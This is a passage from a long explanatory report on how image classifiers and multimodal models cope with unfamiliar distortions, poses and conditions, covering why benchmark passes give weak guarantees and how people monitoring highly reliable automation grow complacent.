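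The results for unusual photographs are more encouraging. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs kept their full effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, and deleting training images that closely resembled those test sets hardly affected accuracy. But neither experiment removed every photograph with an odd viewpoint or odd lighting, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubted in 2023 that a test set like ImageNet-A forms a clear enough category to remove from the training data. CLIP may handle such photographs because it generalises well, or because it saw many similar ones in its web training data.

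### Six artificial distortions

If the web already contains every realistic kind of damage, a test of the unfamiliar has to use unrealistic kinds. Li and colleagues designed six for LAION-C:

- mosaic: replaces each tile of a grid with a small picture of similar average colour
- vertical lines: redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes
- glitched: shifts random blocks sideways and pulls the colours apart
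- luminance checkerboard: changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 × 14 grid
- geometric shapes: covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars
- stickers: pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs

LAION-C contains more than 130,000 images, made by applying each distortion at five intensities to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair. The researchers set the highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision model did no better than guessing, which gets about 6 percent right.

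Li and colleagues give several reasons to think these distortions are unfamiliar to web-trained models. Models scored much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. The researchers also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two datasets. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. These results make a fair case that LAION-C is much less familiar than ImageNet-C, but they don't prove that the training data contain nothing similar. A test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web.

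Low scores could also mean that the distortions had left too little of the object to recognize. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a large web-trained model on 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. The table gives its accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, along with the results for people and for EVA-G, which had the highest overall score of the 58 models they tested.

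| Distortion | Large model, before | Large model, after | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |

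Fine-tuning raised the model's average from 57 to 88 percent, so most of the images still held enough information to classify them. The starting figures for shapes and stickers are uncertain, because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper implies averages of 12 and 45 percent. The improvement also suggests how much exposure to a distortion can help. On the most intense vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19 to 90 percent. If a model's training data had included such images, its high score would be weak evidence of how it handles anything new.

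### Models against people

The human scores come from 19 students who each classified 600 distorted images (11,400 in all) in a darkened cabin. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on a category, and they earned bonuses for good results. They warmed up on other distortions so that they could not practise on the ones in the test.

EVA-G averaged 67.5 percent, against 55.2 percent for the best people and 47.0 percent for the average person. Its lead came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, the best models and the best people were close, and people beat every model on the most intense vertical lines. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9 percent, although its accuracy on undamaged ImageNet photographs was 8.6 points below EVA-G's.

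The best models now match or beat people on distortions that were probably absent from their training data, which Li and colleagues see as real progress and call reassuring. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that a network trained on one kind of noise performed close to chance on another. The new results are strong evidence against the idea that robustness gains come only from training on the kinds of distortion used in the test. Li and colleagues suggest that these models use many cues at once, so they can still classify an image correctly when a distortion destroys one of them.

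ImageNet-C scores were also a useful guide to LAION-C scores. Among 40 models with at least 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which means that in about 83 percent of pairs, the model that did better on ImageNet-C also did better on LAION-C. As with ImageNet-D, part of that agreement must come from differences in the models' general ability.

The lead over people may have narrower causes, though. The EVA models are trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with stickers and shapes. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models then rely on the background. This usually works for boats because they are usually on water, but it would fail for a boat in a car park.

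The human scores are also less reliable than they might seem from the total of 11,400 trials. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The score for the best people therefore combines results from different students. The students also had very little time.

People did much better when they had no time limit. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs in ten categories. Six people stayed above 93 percent accuracy at every pattern strength, while most of the five models often got much worse even at the weakest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers picked a pattern that fooled some models especially often.

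The same study tested 36 models and measured how often various alterations turned a correct answer into a wrong one. That rate fell by only 3.2 percentage points with a tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points with a tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tend to have more training data, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects.

Multimodal models, which take in images and text and answer in words, scored lower on LAION-C than the best specialised classifiers. GPT-4o scored 54.1 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 percent, and both did better than the average person. But these are 2024 models, so their scores are a poor guide to the multimodal models of late 2026. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that such scores depend heavily on the test procedure and label quality.

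LAION-C is still so hard that *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) used only its middle intensity to compare methods of test-time adaptation. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7 percent on ordinary data to 74.9 percent on one out-of-distribution set and 58.9 percent on a harder one. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify how an image is distorted. They do well on rotation and strong blur, but even the best fail on distortions such as jitter. A model that cannot identify a distortion is unlikely to give its user a useful warning about it.

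### Whether people can predict the mistakes

Accuracy counts a model's mistakes without regard to which images they fall on. Error consistency measures whether two observers, such as a person and a model, fail on the same images. Write pₒ for the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ for the share that their accuracies would produce by chance. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

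The result, κ, is 1 if the person and the model fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as chance would produce. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 images right. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If both are actually wrong on 8, they agree on 76, and κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

The best models had become more accurate than people, but no more similar to them. On LAION-C, Li and colleagues report similarity values from 0 to 0.4 between people and models (the caption of their chart gives 0.15 to 0.45), about the same as for older models.

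This matters to a supervisor who decides what to check by how hard an image looks to him. In the example, if he checked only the 20 images he would get wrong himself, he would find just 8 of the model's 20 mistakes. The other 12 are on images he would get right if he looked. Low consistency makes a human check more valuable, but only if the supervisor keeps looking at images that seem easy, and the 2020 warning was that he might stop doing so.

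People do not all fail on the same images either, so a value of 0.4 needs a human comparison. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which people and models classified distorted images. The models were mostly older networks but included CLIP, and almost all were less consistent with people than people were with each other. One person's failure on an image predicted another person's answer better than it predicted any model's. Under heavy blurring, networks of the same type as ResNet-50 had almost no consistency with people. Xu and colleagues connect this with trust, since a model that fails as people do is easier to predict.

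Some newer models fail much as people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also classified. The people got 71.9 percent right, and 34 of the models did better. The average consistency between two people was 0.489, so a model at 0.4 is not far from the human level. Four of the 34 models that beat people on accuracy exceeded 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493).

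Later versions were not always more predictable. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got slightly more silhouettes right than Opus 4.6, but their consistency with people was only 0.329 and 0.389. Differences between individual models are uncertain with 80 images, but across all 45 models the rank correlation between accuracy and consistency was just 0.38. A supervisor who has learned which images one version gets wrong may have to relearn this after an update, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

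## Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses, light and settings

ImageNet-C and LAION-C alter existing photographs. In use, a model also receives images of objects that have fallen over, turned away from the camera or ended up in an unexpected room. An ordinary image filter can't produce such pictures, because the original photograph doesn't show the object's far side. Researchers who want to test these changes have to recreate the scene, either on a computer or with real objects in a real room.

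### Turning a school bus over

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) generated their test pictures by computer. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, all of them objects that a self-driving car might meet, such as a school bus or a traffic light, and that had a matching ImageNet label. With a renderer, a program that computes the picture a camera would take of a 3D scene, they could place each object at any angle and distance against a plain background. They showed the pictures to Inception-v3, a Google classifier that was 77.5 percent accurate on ImageNet.

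A classifier might fail on rendered pictures just because they look artificial. To check, Alcorn and colleagues first rendered each object from 36 ordinary views, and Inception-v3 got 83.2 percent of them right. When they chose angles and positions at random, the classifier was right in only 3.09 percent of poses for the median object. Its mistakes were also hard to predict, since it used 990 of the 1,000 possible labels across the 30 objects.

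The 3 percent figure probably makes the classifier look worse than it was. Some of the random positions were far from the camera, where an object takes up little of the picture, and the correct answers came mostly from nearer positions. Nobody measured how many of the pictures a person could recognise, and Alcorn and colleagues considered naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same paper, the researchers started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time, trying 100 random values. Typically, the smallest change that caused a mistake was a forward or backward tilt of about 8 degrees, a turn of about 10 degrees, or a sideways shift of two pixels. Many larger changes caused no mistake, but 83 percent of the random tilts and 42 percent of the random sideways shifts did.

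They also tried bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points across the three. This small difference is weak evidence of robustness to lighting, because accuracy was only about 3 percent to begin with and had little room to fall.

Inception-v3's confidence was of some use, since it was typically 41 percent for right answers and 21 percent for wrong ones. But it also gave wrong answers with at least 70 percent confidence across the whole range of poses. Checking its answers against another network would not have helped much. On pictures that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90 percent confidence, two other ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, were wrong 99.9 and 99.4 percent of the time. An object detector trained on a different collection of photographs did better, but still got 75.5 percent wrong.

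Alcorn and colleagues then trained an AlexNet on the difficult poses. Its error on new poses of the 30 objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 percent, but its error on seven other objects from the same categories was still 89.2 percent. The network had learned more about those particular objects than about rotation. Similarly, the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise did poorly on another. One likely cause of the original weakness is that ImageNet has few pictures of objects in unusual poses, such as a bus lying on its roof, because people rarely take them.

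### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph real objects in their own homes. The software named an object without showing a picture of it, so that workers would not look for a typical one. It then randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and an animated box on the phone's screen showed how to hold the object. A chair might end up on its back in the bathroom. The researchers checked all 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected photographs were of a screen, taken by workers who didn't own the object.

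ImageNet has labels for 113 of ObjectNet's 313 kinds of object. On these, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29 percent of the ObjectNet images right. Models with better ImageNet scores also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores was not shrinking. Seven people scored around 95 percent, which Barbu and colleagues describe as a preliminary result.

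Clutter does not explain the drop, because the objects are mostly in the middle of the picture and rarely hidden. An unfamiliar style of photography does not seem to be enough to explain it either. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per category raised its accuracy by 10 points, to 39 percent. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. With 64 ObjectNet pictures per category, accuracy reached only 50 percent.

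Barbu and colleagues also estimated how much each factor mattered. They report gaps between the best and worst conditions of about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. The overall drop is well established, but these gaps are probably too large and don't reliably show how much each factor contributed to it. The researchers sorted the conditions from best to worst separately for each kind of object and then averaged, which produces a gap even where the condition makes no difference. With roughly 40 photographs per object and room, chance alone would create a gap of more than 10 points between the best room and the worst.

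### Newer models

The drop has since nearly disappeared for the best models. In *DINOv3* (2025), SigLIP 2, a later model of the same general kind as CLIP, scored 83.1 percent on ImageNet and 84.4 percent on ObjectNet. The version of DINOv3 that can match images with text scored 82.3 and 80.5 percent. Part of the improvement may come from easier scoring. The usual ObjectNet score covers a reduced set of categories, and choosing among fewer labels is easier. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces a test with all 313 categories to remove this bias. Still, easier scoring is unlikely to account for most of a rise from 29 to 84 percent.

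Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) argue in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* that vision transformers, now a standard type of network, have limited robustness because they tend to rely on backgrounds. They retrained several models on 1,500 images to rely on informative parts of the object, such as a bird's beak and wings, and report better accuracy across five shifted test sets, including ObjectNet. The improvement from so little data suggests that the models already had useful features but gave them too little weight.

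Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made the best comparison of people and models on pose alone, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without a background, and asked people and models to choose between two labels, so guessing would give 50 percent. One group of people first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that cut short further processing. Both groups then saw the same pictures again for as long as they liked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

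| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The test is somewhat biased against the networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student, had misclassified them. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80 percent accuracy, still well below people's.

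EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student also held the ImageNet-C record in 2021. In an earlier comparison of 37 networks, it was the best at recognizing objects in unusual poses, failing on only 14.5 percent of random rotations. It is only one model, and a very large one, but it led on both corruptions and pose changes, which no corruption resembles. That counts against the strong form of the claim that benchmark scores are a poor guide to other changes.

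Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to humans in 2024, so rotating an object probably causes little trouble for the best models of late 2026. Changes in viewpoint still hurt performance on other tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether models can judge from pictures how far along a task is. Most did much worse when the camera had moved, especially the small and medium-sized ones. Prompting the models to reason in steps led to only modest improvements, even for strong ones such as GPT-5.

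With no time limit, people took about two seconds per picture and made almost no mistakes, but with only 150 milliseconds they misidentified more than one in ten rotated objects. A supervisor who only glances at the screen therefore loses some of their advantage over the model on the pictures where human help is needed.

These results provide little evidence about how models handle reflections, the example in the 2020 warning. Barbu and colleagues left control of lighting to a future version of ObjectNet, and the objects in the pose experiment had no surroundings to reflect. A model could score 84 percent on ObjectNet and still fail to recognize a mug with a bright window reflected in its glaze.

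### Edits that change the right answer

In all the tests described so far, the correct answer stays the same when the picture changes. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested changes that also alter the correct answer. They used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. After discarding poor results, they had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five leading models of early 2025 how many legs each animal had.

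The models averaged 2.12 percent accuracy. GPT-4.1 did best with 9.52 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right. All five had scored 100 percent on a smaller set of unedited images, so generated pictures were not a problem in themselves. Across seven kinds of material, including logos with an extra stripe, flags with a missing star and altered chessboards, they averaged 17.05 percent. About three quarters of all answers would have been right for the familiar version.

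When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing parts, it identified the number of legs with 95 percent accuracy. The output therefore contained this information, but what the models had learned about animals apparently overrode it. Removing the background, which presumably made the subject less recognisable, raised the models' average accuracy to 38 percent. Telling them to double-check their answers hardly helped. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, did similarly badly. People under time pressure scored between about 45 and 96 percent, depending on the material, so some of the tasks were hard for them too.

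These results do not belong under robustness, and combining them with ObjectNet scores would be misleading. Robustness tests measure how well a model ignores differences, while Vo and colleagues tested how well models notice them. A program that answered "four" for every mammal would be perfectly stable under blur, rotation and fog but would miss every extra leg.

An inspector needs a model that copes with dust and poor light but also detects cracks, which change the right answer even though a cracked part looks almost exactly like a sound one. If he sees that the model copes with dust and poor light, he may conclude that it checks every part carefully. But a model could also cope with them because it is biased toward classifying parts as sound.

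### The Air Force test

In a US Air Force test reported in 2021, an experimental target-recognition program was overconfident after a change of viewpoint. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* attributes the account to Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer. He said the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

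The story is credible because a responsible officer was describing a failure of his own service's technology, but it is weak evidence. It leaves out the number of images and the method used to measure confidence. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the angle may not have been the main cause. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's account of a test.

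If the figures are accurate, a supervisor who trusted the program's confidence scores would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 answers and get 75. If most scores were near the reported 90 percent and he checked only answers below 80 percent, he would check almost none.

Poor visibility can also lower accuracy. Military Times also gives Pentagon figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the US military's system for finding objects in imagery. Maven was right about 60 percent of the time overall and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were right 84 percent of the time overall. They may also do worse in bad weather, but the article doesn't give a separate figure for that.

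### Why no list covers everything

Developers could respond by adding poses, rooms, weather and reflections to the benchmark. The trouble is that these changes combine. Take ten factors: the object's pose, its distance, its material, how much of it is hidden, the camera's angle, the camera's quality, the brightness of the light, the light's direction, the background and the weather. If each has only five possible values, the number of combinations is

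5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

A camera taking one picture per second would need 113 days to record every combination of the ten factors for a single object, and a year and a half if there were an eleventh factor.

Five values is also far too few for some factors. A tilt of 8 degrees could change Inception-v3's answer, so a careful tester might want steps at least that small. That means 45 settings for each of three axes, or 91,125 combinations for rotation alone. ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs are too few to cover every combination in its own design. Four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations for each kind of object, or 187,800 in total.

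Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, makes the same argument about real tasks in general. A single fixed benchmark can hardly capture the combinations that occur in them. One of his examples is a cow on a beach, which a model may call a camel if it has seen cows on grass and camels on sand, though neither the cow nor the beach is unusual.

If each factor acted independently, 50 tests would be enough, one for each value of each factor, however many combinations there were. But factors often interact. When Alcorn and colleagues varied two kinds of rotation together, Inception-v3 recognised vehicles only at some combinations of angles, so a tilt that was safe at one angle of roll caused a mistake at another.

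Bad combinations can also be rare. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, drew on a set of 211 simple image adjustments, such as a certain increase in contrast or in the strength of red. There are about 9.4 million ways to apply three in a row, and about 418 billion ways to apply five. They tested 10,000 random sequences of three on small networks that recognised handwritten digits with 99.3 percent accuracy. The networks coped with many of these, but the worst reduced accuracy to 16 percent on average. A search that repeatedly recombined the most damaging sequences needed only about 1,000 trials to find one that reduced accuracy to 12 percent.

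A short random test would probably miss such cases. If one combination in a thousand is disastrous, 15 random draws will miss all of them 98.5 percent of the time. Volpi and Murino repaired the weakness by adding damaging sequences to the training data. Afterwards, even the worst of 10,000 random sequences left accuracy at about 98 percent. Developers who know which kinds of image changes to search can make a model much safer against them.

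### What passing a list proves

Suppose developers could draw shifts at random from all those that a model will meet in use. Let p be the chance that the model fails on a randomly drawn shift. The chance that it passes n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a perfect record is unlikely, and statisticians usually rule out values of p that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is therefore given by

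(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and these count as independent draws, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of failing the next shift is 18 percent. A model with a perfect record could therefore fail on nearly one new shift in five. But 15 overstates the number of independent draws, because the corruptions come in four groups and resemble each other within a group. A model that handles one kind of blur, for example, will probably handle the next. If each group counts as only one draw, the bound rises to 53 percent. To get the bound below 5 percent, a model would have to pass 59 independent shifts without a failure, and to get it below 1 percent, 299.

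But even these weak guarantees do not apply to ImageNet-C, because its shifts were not drawn at random. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose kinds of damage that a program can imitate, which ruled out cases such as an overturned bus. A sample gives no guarantee about cases it could never have included. Even if all 15 corruptions had been drawn at random from the possible corruptions, the bound would hold only for corruptions, not for poses.

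Developers also know the list in advance. They compare many models on it and publish the best, which can look good by luck. If 20 poor models each independently had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. A bound calculated for a single model chosen beforehand doesn't account for this selection.

The formula also needs a definition of passing, which ImageNet-C does not provide. Even the 2021 record holder got some of the corrupted images wrong. One developer might count a loss of five points on foggy images as a pass and another might not, so the bound would refer to a different event for each.

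Little follows from the list alone, and a model may still be much better than the bound suggests. The formula leaves out everything else that developers know, including that rankings on ImageNet-C partly carry over to ImageNet-D and LAION-C. Hand-picked tests can even be stronger evidence than random ones. If a determined search like Volpi and Murino's finds no serious failure, the model has passed a harder test than random draws, though only for the changes that the search could reach.

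### Proof over a stated range

Certified robustness replaces sampling with a mathematical proof. Let f be the model, x an image and T a transformation whose strength is c. A certificate proves that

f(T(x, c)) = f(x) for every c from a to b

An invented example shows how one calculation can cover infinitely many brightness changes. Suppose a simple model classifies a part as cracked if a weighted sum of a photograph's pixel values is above 0. For one photograph, the sum is 3 and the weights add up to 20. Changing the brightness adds the same amount, c, to every pixel, which adds 20c to the sum. For any c between −0.1 and 0.1, the sum stays between 1 and 5, so the model still classifies the part as cracked.

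A program can check a deep network by passing a range of possible values, rather than a single number, through each of its many layers. The ranges tend to come out wider than necessary. If the final range includes 0, the program cannot certify the model's answer, even if that answer would never have changed.

A certificate proves that a model's answer stays the same for one image under one stated kind of change. Within those limits it is stronger than any number of passed tests, but it does not prove that the answer is right, so a model that calls a cracked part undamaged can receive a certificate for its mistake. Changes in pose are especially hard to certify, because the picture after a rotation depends on surfaces that the original photograph did not show. A proof would need a 3D model of the object, and would then hold for that object. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can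 See It, So Should Your System*, point out that earlier testing and verification covered only changes almost too small for people to see. A certificate for those changes would give little assurance about visible ones such as frost.

### What people can still recognise

Hu and colleagues proposed a different standard, which is that a change too mild to affect people's answers should not affect the model's either. This settles how strong a change the model has to withstand. They first needed a common scale, since a given setting for blur and a given setting for brightness may differ greatly in their effect. Their scale uses an existing measure of how much visual information survives in an altered picture, called visual information fidelity, or VIF:

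visual change = 1 − VIF

The measure of visual change is 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unreadable. About 2,000 people looked for cars in images with eight kinds of alteration. For frost, their accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. Based on these limits, a model's accuracy should not fall within the first range, and its answers should be as consistent as people's within the second. Software can check both requirements by altering many test images and running the model on them. Hu and colleagues did this for 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

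The standard is much better than an arbitrary severity scale, and it needs no access to the model's internals. But it gives no guidance on which changes to test. The researchers first found 954 relevant entries in a checklist of hazards for computer vision. Of the 50 image alterations in two software libraries, 31 suited the method, and the experiment used eight, all of which change pixels. The scale works only for alterations such as noise, blur and contrast, so it cannot measure the difference between an upright bus and an overturned one.

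The idea could still be extended to pose. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, rotation did not lower people's accuracy when they had enough time, so the requirement would be that it not lower a model's accuracy either. The five vision networks would have failed by a wide margin. Gemini 1.5 Flash would strictly have failed too, although its drop from 100 to 97.7 percent was only about two mistakes. The result would also depend on how long people could look, because accuracy fell by 20 points among those who had only 40 milliseconds. A fair requirement therefore has to state the viewing time, which would probably differ between a driving system and a factory inspector.

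### Restricting the conditions

The remaining option is to use the model only in conditions where developers have tested it. Groh recommends making a model's limitations clear as one way to prevent unexpected errors. A factory can go further by fixing the camera in place, shutting out daylight and using a conveyor that delivers every part the same way up, so that most of the ten factors hardly vary.

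This also restores the bound, because the factory can sample its own working conditions at random over several weeks, which nobody can do for all possible distribution shifts. If the model passes 59 independently drawn conditions, the manager can say with 95 percent confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5 percent of such conditions, as long as the factory's conditions stay as they were during the test.

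Sometimes developers can redesign the objects too. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) computed patterns that make an object easier for a classifier to recognise. Adding a patch covering 5 percent of the picture raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's corruptions by an average of 31.7 points, although the researchers had used no corrupted images to design it. In a simulator, a drone landed more reliably in bad weather on a pad with such a pattern. A company can add these patterns to its own landing pads and machine parts, but not to pedestrians or an enemy's missiles.

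Restriction works less well where the user can't choose the conditions. According to Defense One, militaries may have many images of a target from one viewpoint and very few from others, and can't request the missing ones. But a written limit might have helped in the Air Force test. Limiting the program to data from one type of sensor at an oblique angle would have excluded the second set of data before anyone saw a result.

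A model's confidence may not show when the limit no longer holds. The Air Force program's confidence was 90 percent outside the conditions it was trained on. Software can record which camera is in use and at what angle, but it can't detect a change that nobody thought to measure, such as a new coating that makes the parts shiny. A person has to notice that change, perhaps after months of seeing the model be right.

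## People monitoring automation that rarely fails

Long before image classifiers were in common use, psychologists were asking how well people monitor a machine that is usually right. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft, but much of its argument applies to any system a person supervises.

When a designer considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible, the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

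Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She adds that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

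Taking over is hard too, because skills fade without practice and an operator who has only been watching has little idea what the process has been doing. Emergencies also tend to require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Some of this matters less for image classifiers. Someone who lets a model sort mugs for a year will still recognize a mug, though an inspector might lose the skill of spotting hairline cracks. She also thought automatic systems should "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. This concern applies well to robust models. A fragile classifier starts making mistakes in light fog, which warns its user, while a robust one may give no sign of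 trouble until the fog is too thick for it as well.

### Constant and changing reliability

The first experimental evidence that people monitor automation badly in this way came ten years later. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, either stayed at one level (high or low) or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

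After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. But the sessions lasted no longer than the half hour Bainbridge gives as the limit of attention, so this may not hold for a whole shift.

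The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and some of the steady routines were poor, so this is not quite evidence that better machines make people careless. But the finding may still apply to robust vision models. Someone using a model that does well in sunshine and badly in fog keeps seeing that it can fail. A robust model does about equally well in both, so it is steadier as well as more accurate.

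Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, compared levels of reliability more directly. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. One test was whether they would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability increased, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse with experience and was poorest on the most demanding displays. These findings are close to the evidence needed to support the claim about people.

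Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies, so it should not count as separate confirmation. It also reports that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were worse at monitoring overall.

### What an aid gains and what it costs

Skitka's flying task also shows how an aid can be worth having even if it makes people less vigilant. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. It was right about 88 events, silent about six and wrong about six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

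The table gives the average number of correct responses. The last two figures in the row for silent events come from subtracting the number of missed events from six, and the figures for wrong instructions come from subtracting the other rows from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
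| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People without the aid outperformed people with it on the 12 of 100 events where the aid failed, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) stress this result in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better. They gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on about 20 percent of events. They would probably have checked a worse aid more often, though.

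On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its instructions were right, but both figures were actually 94 percent. Overestimating its reliability therefore cannot explain most of their mistakes. A better predictor was the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. It correlated at 0.44 with missing events and 0.66 with following wrong instructions.

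It is less clear whether the students with the highest opinion of the aid made the most mistakes. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds, which fits Bailey and Scerbo's results. But the conclusion in Skitka's text is the opposite. The table is probably more reliable, since the conclusion in the text seems to come from a misread minus sign.

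In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a partner, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had no measurable effect. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. The result for pairs is weaker than it looks, because the partner also had multiplication problems to solve.

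### Searching for rare faults

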